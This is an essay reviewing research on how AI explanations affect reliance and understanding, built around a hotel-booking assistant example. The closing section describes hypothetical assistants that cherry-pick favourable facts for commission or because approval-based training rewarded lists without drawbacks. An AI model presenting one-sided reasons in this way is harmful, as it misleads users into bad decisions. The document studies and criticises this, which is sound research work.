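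People who received AI recommendations, with or without explanations, did better than those who had no AI help. They complied more with explained recommendations than with unexplained ones, but did not make better decisions. They tended to agree more when the reasons were persuasive and consistent. Lane and colleagues also report some evidence that reasons led people to reject unconventional ideas with high potential, which is a form of overreliance when the AI recommends rejection.

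An earlier version gave a more favourable impression. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making* summarises a 2024 working paper on the same experiment, with 72 expert and 156 non-expert screeners. It calls the explained advice "particularly effective", especially for subjective criteria, on the grounds that people were significantly more likely to follow it. That is evidence of compliance, but a reader could easily mistake it for evidence of better decisions. The summary does warn that people may accept the AI's reasons uncritically on subjective matters.

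If persuasion is the problem, more persuasive explanations should do more harm. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 320 people after registering their hypotheses. Participants predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. After practice, each person made 20 predictions and learned after each one whether it was right.

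All participants saw GPT-4o's prediction and a table of facts about the person. A quarter of them saw only this, and the rest also read an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. Marusich and colleagues produced the extremely persuasive explanations by telling the model to use propaganda and logical fallacies. One of these argued that a woman who worked only 28 hours a week had a high income, and praised her short hours as a strategic choice.

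The researchers expected more persuasive explanations to lower accuracy and increase reliance. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and reliance did not rise steadily with persuasiveness. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone. The increase for somewhat persuasive explanations fell just short of significance, and the extreme ones had less effect, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

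The AI was right roughly 70% of the time, so following it more often should have made people more accurate if they had followed right and wrong predictions equally. Accuracy did not improve, and a further analysis suggests why. People in every group followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, but much of the increase in the explanation groups came from following wrong predictions. The gap was clearest when people saw the prediction alone. This would mean that explanations made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones, which is a stronger criticism than the one made of supporting facts. However, Marusich and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance and present it as exploratory.

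Some participants did better than the AI, which required rejecting at least some of its mistakes. About 30% did better with the prediction alone and 31% with a neutral explanation, compared with 23% and 24% in the two persuasive groups. The difference was not statistically significant.

Bansal and colleagues (2021), whom Palod and colleagues cite, had already found that explanations made people agree more with an AI's recommendations, whether or not these were correct. That experiment predates today's chatbots, so the effect does not depend on fluent text from a language model. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Schemmer and colleagues, which combined the results of many experiments and found that explanations often do not make decisions more accurate than the AI's prediction alone.

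In these experiments, people followed an AI more often when it gave reasons, including when its advice was wrong, although the increase for wrong answers in the examination experiment was too small to rule out chance. The medical students did better on average with explanations, but the people who screened innovations or predicted incomes did not. The AI's accuracy alone cannot explain this difference, since it was about as accurate in the income and student tasks as in the medical one.

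### Whether wrong answers come with worse reasons

An explanation can help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if explanations for the two differ noticeably. Human explanations sometimes do. Khanna and colleagues describe work by Graeber, Roth and Schesch (2024), who found that explanations helped accurate information spread from person to person, largely because people gave richer explanations for correct answers. Khanna and colleagues argue that an AI's explanations lack this clue because they are about equally rich whether the answer is right or wrong.

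The examination experiment offers some support. Participants said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The published percentages imply that they found the second model's one-sided explanations helpful for 84% of right answers and 82% of wrong ones. They found reasoning traces helpful for 62% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones, so a trace that seemed unhelpful was at least a weak sign of a wrong answer. Participants responded to that sign, accepting 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful but only 36% when they found it unhelpful.

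The same consideration shows how an explanation might reduce overreliance. According to Palod and colleagues, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations from a language model increased reliance on both right and wrong answers to general-knowledge questions. But people relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources or when the explanation was inconsistent. An inconsistency gives the reader a reason to doubt the answer, even if she knows nothing about the subject, and a source gives her something to check. Ding and colleagues found that even random citations raised trust, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the result for sources, because they asked people how much they trusted an answer, whereas Kim and colleagues measured what people did with it.

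The Lisbon traveller has less chance of spotting a bad recommendation than most of these participants had, because all four facts about the hotel are true. An explanation for a wrong exam answer must contain a mistake that a good enough student could find, since sound reasoning can't lead to a false result. The clinical reasons that the medical students saw are closer to the hotel facts, because a patient can have the symptoms the AI mentions and still have a different disease.

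But the medical students had already read the whole case, and the people who predicted incomes could see the full table, so they could notice if the AI left out a symptom or a woman's short working week. The traveller sees only what the assistant shows her, so these experiments may underestimate how often she would accept a bad hotel. They may also overestimate it, because the model in the examination experiment wrote an argument for every wrong answer it received, whereas some hotels are so bad that the assistant could not find four good things to report.

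## Understanding and the feeling of understanding

After reading the four facts, the traveller may feel that she understands the recommendation. Real understanding would be a good basis for relying on the assistant, because people who understand a system know when to doubt it. But she can feel that she understands the recommendation when she doesn't, so researchers need to test separately for the feeling and the understanding.

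### What understanding lets a user do

In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, Ylikoski (2009) treats understanding as an ability. A person who understands something knows what it depends on, so she can work out what would happen if those things changed. She can show her understanding by controlling it, predicting what it will do, or explaining it to someone else.

A user **understands** a recommendation system to the extent that she can predict what it would recommend in a changed case, when it would fail, and what would reverse its recommendation. Understanding comes in degrees, and a person can understand one thing but not another. Ylikoski's example is a personal computer, which most people can use without knowing how it works inside. Likewise, the traveller can understand the hotel, the assistant, both or neither.

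| | About the hotel | About the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| **Changed case** | Would the hotel suit her if she came by car? | Would the assistant still recommend it if she came by car? |
| **Failure** | What could spoil her stay? | What kinds of bad hotel does it recommend? |
| **Reversal** | What would make the guesthouse a better choice? | What would make it recommend the guesthouse? |

The **feeling of understanding** is the sense that one has grasped why something is so. People can understand something without this feeling. *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (Trout, 2002) describes experiments in which people heard several speakers say a series of words. They later recognised words faster in those voices than in new ones, although they had not noticed learning anything about the voices.

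### The case against the feeling

Trout argues that people treat the feeling of understanding as a sign that an explanation is correct, but that the feeling is unreliable. Ptolemy was confident that the earth was at the centre of the universe, and Galen presumably felt he understood melancholy when he blamed it on black bile. Trout attributes the feeling largely to two biases.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once we know it. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were, and later asked them to recall their estimates. After three to six months, 84% remembered their estimates as more accurate than they had been. Someone who reads a recommendation before the reasons for it may make a similar mistake, because the reasons will seem to lead to the answer she already has.

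The other bias is **overconfidence**. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1977) asked people about the most frequent causes of death in the United States and had them give odds that their answers were correct. When people gave odds of 100 to 1, they should have been right about 99% of the time, but they were right 73% of the time. Even when they gave odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, they were right only 85% to 90% of the time.

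Ylikoski points out that none of Trout's evidence comes from studies of how people judge explanations. Other researchers have also questioned whether people are overconfident in general, which weakens Trout's argument because it assumes they are. Ylikoski finds better support in experiments by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

Rozenblit and Keil (2002) tested how well people know the limits of their own understanding. *Understanding, fast and shallow* and Ylikoski describe the procedure:

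1. Participants learned to rate their understanding on a seven-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of these worked, and then rated their initial understanding again.
4. They answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and gave another rating.
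5. They read an expert's explanation and rated their initial understanding one last time.

The ratings fell sharply, and many participants were shocked by how little they knew. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the **illusion of explanatory depth**. People overrated their knowledge of mechanisms much more than their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), procedures (such as cooking pasta) or film plots, so general overconfidence does not explain the result.

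Ylikoski lists four causes that Keil suggested, and all of them could affect someone using a booking assistant.

- People mistake what they can see in front of them for what they know. The four facts stay on the traveller's screen while she decides.
- People who know what a part does assume that they know how it works. She may know that the assistant "finds hotels to suit you" and have no idea how.
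- It is hard to tell when an explanation is complete, so people cannot easily test themselves against it.
- People seldom have to explain how things work, so they seldom discover that they can't.

Everyday language may add to the confusion. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks, "How does this work?" They want instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. People may therefore rate their understanding of a mechanism by answering an easier question about how to use it. Similarly, when asked whether she understands the recommendation, the traveller may answer a question about the hotel.

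A fall in ratings shows that people changed their minds about how much they knew, but it doesn't measure their knowledge. An international survey, *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change, nutrition, poverty* (2020), compared people's claims with their answers. More than 70% said they could explain climate change, but only 41% could identify its accepted scientific definition and explanation from lists of three. For healthy nutrition, the figures were over 70% and at least 63%. The gap therefore depends on the topic, and it would probably have been wider if the survey had asked people to write the explanations themselves.

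### How a sense of clarity ends inquiry

A false feeling of understanding does more harm if it stops people from looking further, and the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021) that it often does. Nguyen proposes that people use confusion as a signal to keep investigating and clarity as a signal that they have thought enough. People need some signal like this because nobody has time to investigate everything. But anyone who can make an idea seem clear can then get people to stop before they find its flaws. It is also easier to make an idea seem clear if it does not have to be accurate.

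This can happen without any intention to deceive. Nguyen describes a university where he had to enter his students' test scores in a database, which linked the scores to course goals, then to department goals, and then to the university's official values, such as "Community". He could see how everything connected and could easily justify his course in terms the administration accepted. Such a system gives its users a strong sense of clarity, and they may never ask whether the scores are a good measure of education.

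The four hotel facts are simple and agree with each other, so nothing in them would leave the traveller confused enough to look further.

Nguyen offers his account as a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work. His account fits Enke's finding that people neglected hidden numbers less after a short reminder, which suggests they had stopped thinking too soon. But Enke did not measure how clear the task seemed to them, so the finding supports the hypothesis only indirectly.

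### What can be said for the feeling

Ylikoski thinks the feeling of understanding is fallible but useful. Understanding anything completely would take impractically long, so people benefit from a rough sense of when they know enough to act. The feeling also gives them the confidence to try things, and it motivates them to learn because satisfying their curiosity is pleasant. A traveller who enjoys working out why one part of Lisbon suits her better than another may go on to learn a lot about the city.

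The feeling of understanding sometimes accompanies excellent explanations too. Trout concedes that Darwin found natural selection a very satisfactory explanation of the origin of species, but would still have us ignore the feeling and judge explanations by their predictions. Nguyen replies that this may suit scientists working over generations, but not people who must make many quick decisions with limited attention.

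He also cites Reber and Unkelbach (2010), who studied people's tendency to believe statements that are easy to process. They concluded that believing such statements is a good rule where most of the statements people meet are true. The rule would work for the traveller on each of the four facts, which are all true. But her mistake would be to stop reading after them, and the rule doesn't help with missing facts.

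Another defence is that users may not need to understand the system themselves. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) accepts that most people's understanding is coarse and that they overrate it, but notes that science succeeds because scientists learn to draw on what others understand. The traveller could similarly rely on a competent tester who has checked the assistant. That would be a good reason to use it, whether or not she felt she understood it.

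An experiment could settle much of this dispute by measuring both the feeling of understanding and actual understanding in the same people. Researchers would give supporting facts to only some users, ask all of them how well they understood the system, and then have them predict its recommendations in changed cases. If the facts raised both the self-ratings and the prediction scores, the feeling would be a usable guide to understanding. If they raised only the self-ratings, Trout would be right about explanations of this kind. Researchers could also record whether users then looked for more information, to learn whether the feeling encourages learning or ends it.

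The answer may well be different for the hotel and the assistant. Mills and Keil (2004) report in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* that adults judge their knowledge of facts much more accurately than their knowledge of how things work. The traveller probably has a fair idea of how much she knows about the hotel's breakfast, but a much poorer idea of how well she understands the way the assistant works.

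### Tests on explained systems

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues tested how well 17 participants understood a song recommendation system. Each participant named five artists. The system found 15 listeners with similar tastes and took 20 more artists from their listening histories. It then chose among those artists' songs using 100 decision trees, each a series of simple tests on features such as loudness and tempo.

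The participants listened to up to eight recommended songs and received explanations on paper. Kulesza and colleagues varied the explanations' **soundness**, or how truthfully each part describes the system, and their **completeness**, or how much of the system they describe. The most sound explanations showed some of the actual decision trees. The least sound replaced them with a much simpler rule about a single feature. The most complete explanations included all 15 similar listeners and a chart of the whole process, while the least complete showed five listeners and no chart.

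After each song, participants said why they thought the system had recommended it, and they answered further questions at the end. Kulesza and colleagues subtracted the number of incorrect statements each person made about the system from the number of correct ones and converted the result to a score from 0 to 10.

- **Sound and complete:** these participants had three of the four best scores and trusted their explanations most.
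- **Complete but not sound:** they had the second-highest average score, but gave the three lowest ratings of trust. One complained that the explanation kept coming back to loudness.
- **Sound but not complete:** they trusted their explanations more than the previous group did, but their scores were among the worst.
- **Medium on both:** most had scores near the bottom, although the researchers had expected this to be the best compromise.

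The group with sound but incomplete explanations is closest to the Lisbon traveller, because what they read was true but left a lot out. They trusted their explanations more than people with a fuller, simplified account did, but understood the system less. Participants also found it hard to notice omissions. When they rated how accurate and how complete their explanations were, the two ratings differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale.

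Each group had only four or five people, so these results are suggestive at best. Participants rated their trust in the explanations, not in the system, and there was no group without explanations. The incomplete explanations also did not favour the recommended songs the way the four facts favour the hotel. Even with a full list of the song features the system used, every participant at some point assumed that it used something else, such as the singer's tone of voice.

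Kulesza and colleagues measured how well participants understood the system, but not how well they felt they understood it. They describe an earlier study by Cramer and colleagues in which explanations of why a system considered two items similar led people to believe that they understood the system, but nobody tested whether they did. In the examination experiment by Palod and colleagues, participants rated one-sided explanations as the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written those explanations.

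*My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations that had nothing to do with how a system worked. Eighty people guessed whether each of ten old Eurovision songs had come first or last, then saw an AI's predictions and could change their answers. The AI was fake, and half of its predictions were wrong. Half of the participants also read explanations by ChatGPT, each built around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

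People who read these explanations followed the AI less often and were more critical of its performance, but reported trusting it more. Only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire, so the evidence on trust is weak. By chance, the group with explanations had also made better guesses before seeing the AI's recommendation, which may be why they were less willing to change them. The researchers removed the questions about how understandable the AI seemed, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the invented reasons produced a feeling of understanding.

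*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) suggests that people may believe they already know what they could easily get from a search engine or an AI. They may also mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one if they overestimate how much its source knows.

### Knowing the hotel but not the assistant

The four facts help the traveller understand the hotel. She can now predict that she will not need a taxi from the station and that she will get her money back if she cancels. She could not have predicted either from the hotel's name alone.

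But if the assistant chose the hotel for the commission, they make her worse at predicting what it will recommend. If someone asks whether it would still recommend the hotel if the hotel were three kilometres from the station, she will probably say no, and she will be wrong. Before reading the explanation, she would have said she didn't know.

The four facts can also raise her trust in the assistant more than they justify. If she already knows that it is right 60% of the time, four facts about one hotel give her no reason to expect better advice about the next. If she does not know its record, they give her a small reason. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the assistant is a good one, right 80% of the time, or a poor one, right 40% of the time. She therefore expects it to be right 60% of the time. Using the earlier figures, the chance that it can find four favourable facts is:

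good assistant: 0.8 × 0.989 + 0.2 × 0.618 = 0.915

poor assistant: 0.4 × 0.989 + 0.6 × 0.618 = 0.766

Both assistants can usually produce the list, so seeing it raises the chance that she has the good one only from 50% to 54%. She should now expect its next recommendation to be right 62% of the time, but she will expect 66% if she wrongly assumes that it chose its four topics before looking for facts. The error grows if she reads similar lists for hotels in three cities before staying in any of them. She will then expect 74%, although the three lists justify only 65%.

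### Facts that connect the reasons

Some added facts do deepen understanding. Nguyen describes understanding as involving both knowing facts and seeing how they connect. A fact that shows a connection can help the traveller answer questions about cases where the details differ.

Suppose one night at the Lisbon hotel costs €120 and she has budgeted €100. The assistant tells her that the price is over her budget, but that she will save about €12 on breakfast and €10 on a taxi. The real cost is then €98, which she can afford. She can also see that it would be over her budget if she never eats breakfast (€110) or if she comes by car (€108). The breakfast and the station were already on the original list, but she could not have done this calculation without the price and the savings.

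Kulesza and colleagues found some evidence that connections help. Participants rarely referred to the chart of the whole process, but half of those who did described the process correctly, a higher share than for any other part of the explanations.

Connections also make an explanation feel clear, so an adviser who wants to mislead has a reason to invent them. The traveller can check this one with simple arithmetic and local prices. But the calculation only shows why the hotel is affordable, which may not be why the assistant chose it. To test that, she could tell the assistant that she is coming by car and never eats breakfast, and see whether it still recommends the hotel.

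## When supporting facts help the user

The traveller could check the sums for breakfast and taxis because the assistant gave her the figures. Supporting facts help a user catch errors in this way only if she can check the recommendation, knows enough to judge what she finds, and expects the check to be worth the effort.

### Reasons that settle the answer

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify whether a recommendation is correct. They set a high standard for improvement, complementary performance, which requires a person with an AI to do better than either would alone.

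They compare two explanations that both use highlighted text. In the first, someone asks where Albert Einstein was born. The AI answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence about his birth in a trusted source, which confirms the answer. In the second, the AI judges a film review to be positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects and the theme. The praise is genuine, but the reviewer goes on to complain about the characters and concludes that the film was terrible.

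As with the list of four hotel facts, checking the highlighted praise would not expose the mistake. The user has to read the rest of the review to find it.

Users also find it harder to verify an AI's claim that one option is better than the others. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the AI names the nearest exit and draws the path to it. The user can see that the path works but not that the other exits are further away. They predict that drawing this one path would not produce complementary performance, but that drawing the shortest path to each exit would. Similarly, four facts about one hotel can't show that it is better than the others in Lisbon. The same facts about three hotels would at least let the traveller compare them.

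When users can verify answers, even an AI that is usually wrong can help them. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let a person recognise when it is right. She accepts those answers and works out the rest herself with 80% accuracy. This raises her overall accuracy from 80% to 82% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8).

Fok and Weld also argue that verifiability matters more than faithfulness for a single decision. The sentence about Ulm would settle the question even if the AI had found it after answering.

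They support their theory with a table of 29 published results. By their classification, explanations allowed verification in five cases, and all five achieved complementary performance, meaning that people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Of the other 24 results, 21 did not achieve it. The remaining three did, but people in those cases also achieved it when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

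The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were public, which may have influenced their choices. Their standard also excludes some real benefits. They acknowledge that in some experiments people made better decisions with explanations than with recommendations alone, though not better than the AI did by itself. That improvement would still help a traveller who chooses hotels badly.

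### Evidence within reach

Few recommendations come with a sentence that proves them, but users can often read the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested this with 208 people, who each saw eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, an AI had given a verdict of true or false and a percentage for its certainty. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research, and they could click to open the two documents behind it on the same screen.

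One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating as much energy as people had used to build it. Anyone who opened the documents could see that this came from a misleading quotation, which left out part of the original text. According to the full text, a badly placed windmill might never generate that much energy, but one on a good site could do so in three years or less.

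All participants had access to the documents. One group saw only the verdict and the certainty, while the other two also read an explanation of either the verdict or the AI's uncertainty.

| What people read | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | People who opened all the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty only | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
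| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The explanations did not significantly change how often people used right or wrong verdicts, whereas many earlier experiments found that explanations increased overreliance. Some participants noticed errors by comparing the explanation with the documents.

However, people who read an explanation were much less likely to open all the documents, so they seem to have relied on it in place of some checking. Checking less did little harm here, perhaps because the explanations quoted the documents and most people still opened at least one. Warren and colleagues warn that an explanation built on cherry-picked evidence could be highly persuasive, and that users might not notice the cherry-picking if the documents were longer or more complex.

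The experiment doesn't show how much the documents themselves improved decisions, because every group had them. Participants also had unusually easy access to the evidence. In an earlier experiment that provided links to outside pages, people clicked at least one link only 22% to 28% of the time.

Adding a link to each of the booking assistant's four facts would not solve the traveller's problem. The link for the new rooms, for example, would lead to photographs that only confirm the rooms are new. A link to all the guest reviews would be more useful, because the assistant would not have selected the reviews to support its recommendation.

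### Knowing enough to judge the reasons

People may also see the evidence without knowing what it means. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 623 people without medical training each judged whether 12 photographs showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They judged every photograph both with and without help from an AI, which was right about ten of the 12.

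Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also read an explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. The table shows how much the AI's help changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Answer, confidence and written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

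Two other groups saw either a heat map of the photograph or similar photographs, and their results fell between these. The extra harm from written explanations when the AI was wrong was statistically significant, but the differences in overall accuracy between explanation types were not.

Written explanations did better overall because the AI was right five times in six. On these figures, they would do worse than the answer and confidence alone if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but missing a melanoma is much worse than worrying about a harmless mole.

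The misleading explanations usually described signs that were present. In one case, the AI mistook a benign but abnormal-looking mole for melanoma, and its explanation said, "The shape of one half does not match the other half". A person can see in the photograph that the mole is uneven, but she probably doesn't know how often harmless moles are uneven too, so she can't judge how strongly the unevenness suggests melanoma.

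Experts should be better at judging this. Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, which was to look at photographs of skin conditions and write down up to three possible diagnoses. Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article on the version that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, lead author Orson Xu says that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while for less experienced users "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them".

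This is plausible, but the physicians' results are weaker evidence for it than they seem. Without the AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not have fallen by 21 points. Accuracy also doesn't reflect all overreliance. A physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice but is no less accurate.

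Xu and colleagues gave the same task to 320 medical students, and more of the students than of the physicians were "deferential". But they counted anyone as deferential who got some answers right when the AI was right and none right when it was wrong. That includes people who ignored the AI's wrong advice and made different mistakes. Written explanations did not clearly help the physicians. Their accuracy rose by 17.7 points with written explanations and by about 26 points with the answer and confidence alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

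Better evidence that experts can use reasons comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each from scans and short descriptions. The radiologists had one of four kinds of help:

- **No AI.**
- **Short answer:** a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation.
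- **Step-by-step explanation:** a diagnosis with the reasoning for it set out in full.
- **List:** five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, with a brief comment on each.

Radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw short answers. They followed correct diagnoses 91% to 94% of the time, compared with 81% to 90% for short answers, depending on whether the explanation was also correct. They followed wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time, about as often as the group with short answers (25.0% to 30.6%). Step-by-step explanations therefore seem to have reduced underreliance with little or no increase in overreliance.

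Some of the improvement came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it explained itself step by step and in 75% when it gave short answers. Spitzer and colleagues still found an advantage for step-by-step explanations after adjusting statistically for this difference. They found no significant advantage among cases where GPT-4 was equally correct in every format, but this analysis left out many of the cases in which its help mattered most.

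The list did surprisingly badly. When its first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists still followed it 63.3% to 80.0% of the time, even though they could see four alternatives. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering diagnoses not on it. Enke's participants were similarly reluctant to think about numbers they could not see.

### Whether checking is worth the effort

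Users who can check a recommendation may still decide not to. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain from a correct answer. On this account, explanations reduce overreliance when they make checking much easier.

The researchers tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who worked on mazes with a simulated AI. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which was correct, and the AI's accuracy was usually 80%. Some people saw only its answer, while others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

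- **Difficulty of the maze.** Highlighted paths reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide and 50 high. They made no clear difference in the small and medium ones. People could solve a small maze themselves, so the path saved them little work.
- **Difficulty of the explanation.** Some people got the path in words ("left, up, right, up") and had to trace it themselves. They overrelied more than people with highlighted paths, and about as much as people with no explanation.
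- **Obvious mistakes.** When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw this version.
- **Payment.** People overrelied less when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent.

In the final experiment, people also put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to follow and on explanations for harder mazes.

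These experiments show that explanations can reduce overreliance even when users aren't forced to think. But Vasconcelos and colleagues designed the AI so that every wrong answer came with a visible mistake, such as a path through a wall. The hotel list has no such mistake, because all four facts are true.

A list of true facts can even make checking seem less worthwhile. Suppose that a bad hotel would cost the traveller the equivalent of €100, and that reading the guest reviews would expose 80% of bad hotels without putting her off any good ones. The reviews are then worth:

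chance that the hotel is wrong × 0.8 × €100

A traveller who knows how the assistant chose its facts is 71% sure of the hotel, so reading the reviews is worth about €23 to her (0.29 × 0.8 × €100). A traveller who takes the list at face value is 93% sure, so reading them is worth about €6 to her. If both value the time it takes to read the reviews at €10, only the first traveller will read them.

### An experiment in which both kinds of error fell

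Most of the experiments so far found that explanations either increased overreliance or left it about the same. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. The researchers split 80 science and engineering students into four groups of 20 and gave each student ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The AI answered six of the ten correctly, and the students earned money for each correct answer.

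| What students saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Student's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and explanation by human experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students with ChatGPT-5's explanations accepted more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones as well as more willing to accept the AI's answers. They were the only group to score higher than the AI, which scored 60%. They still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes, though correcting a mistake required choosing the right option, not just rejecting the AI's choice.

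In the skin-cancer experiment, by contrast, written explanations made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. Several differences between the tasks could explain the different results.

In Fok and Weld's terms, an LSAT logic question is much easier to verify than a judgment about a mole in a photograph. The question contains everything needed to answer it, so a student can compare the explanation with the passage and look for a step that doesn't follow. Judging the mole requires medical knowledge that is not in the photograph, and the explanation is often the user's only source of it.

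The format of an explanation may also matter. Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit logic questions because both consist of language, while visual problems require people to translate words into shapes. They ran a similar experiment with 100 students on visual puzzles, using a different AI. Students with written explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, the lowest rate for any kind of AI help in that experiment, though the differences between the kinds were not statistically significant. In a smaller experiment with 27 students and the same type of puzzle, explanations increased students' confidence but not their accuracy, compared with seeing the AI's answer alone.

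The content of the explanations may be the most important difference for the argument about supporting facts. The prompt asked ChatGPT-5 to comment on every answer option, not only the one it preferred. This gives students material for comparing the answers, which an explanation that argues for a single answer does not. The radiologists' list also covered several options and misled many of them, but it did not always include the correct diagnosis, whereas the options in a multiple-choice question always include the correct answer.

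None of these differences fully explains why ChatGPT-5's explanations helped so much more than those by human experts. The groups were small, and each participant answered only ten questions. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test statistic for corrected mistakes as for overall accuracy, which may be a copying error. The rise in accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5% is large enough to take seriously, but another team should repeat the experiment before designers rely on the result.

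### What users lose without reasons

In the LSAT study, explanations also reduced underreliance, the rejection of good advice. Students who saw only the AI's answer rejected 37.5% of its right answers, compared with 10.8% for students who also read ChatGPT-5's explanation. For every 100 questions, of which the AI would get 60 right, explanations would produce 24 more correct answers. About 16 of these, or two thirds, would come from students accepting right answers they would otherwise have rejected, and the other eight from students correcting the AI's mistakes.

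The same effect explains the overall gain in the skin-cancer experiment. For every 1,000 photographs, adding written explanations to the AI's answer and confidence led to about 40 more correct judgements when the AI was right and about 11 fewer when it was wrong.

We can compare these gains and losses using the traveller's choice between the recommended hotel and the guesthouse. If a right hotel is worth €35 more to her than the guesthouse and a wrong one €65 less, she should book the hotel only if she is at least 65% sure it is right, as in the earlier example. The table shows the results over 1,000 recommendations, assuming she knows how the assistant chooses its facts.

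| What she sees | Right hotels booked | Wrong hotels booked | Total gain over the guesthouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | 0 | 0 | €0 |
| Four favourable facts, when available | 594 | 247 | €4,735 |
| All ten facts | 510 | 66 | €13,560 |

She is better off with the four facts than with no reasons, although all ten would be worth almost three times as much to her. A traveller who took the four facts at face value would make the same bookings and gain the same amount, because 71% and 93% are both above the 65% she needs.

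Her mistake would matter if a bad hotel were worse for her. Suppose she has an important meeting in the morning, and a good hotel is worth only €20 more to her than the guesthouse, while a noisy or dirty one is worth €80 less. She should then book only if she is at least 80% sure the hotel is good. If she knows how the assistant chose its facts, she will be 71% sure, stay at the guesthouse and lose nothing. If she takes the list at face value, she will be 93% sure, book all 841 hotels and lose €7,880 over the 1,000 recommendations.

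## Explanations written to persuade

Three assistants could recommend the Lisbon hotel and give a traveller the same four facts. If she takes those facts at face value, she loses the same amount of money whether or not anyone meant to mislead her.

- **The commission assistant.** The company earns money from each booking, so its designers told the assistant to show four good points whenever it can find them.
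- **The approval assistant.** Its designers gave no such instruction. They trained it to produce answers that users rate highly, and users gave higher ratings to lists without drawbacks.
- **The listing assistant.** It reports everything it found about the hotel. But it looked only at the hotel's own website, which gives four good points and doesn't mention the noise or the dirty bathrooms.

If each list appears whenever the hotel has at least four good points, all three lists are equally strong evidence. The traveller should then be 71% sure of the hotel, and if she is 93% sure, all three explanations have misled her. An explanation can therefore mislead even if no one at the booking company intended it to. Trying to persuade someone also does not necessarily mislead them. In the theory of Bayesian persuasion, the prosecutor tries to get convictions, but the judge's beliefs remain correct.

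Intent can still matter to the traveller, because a commission may affect which hotel the assistant recommends as well as how it describes the hotel. If hotels chosen for their commission are right only 40% of the time, she should be 52% sure after reading the same four facts.

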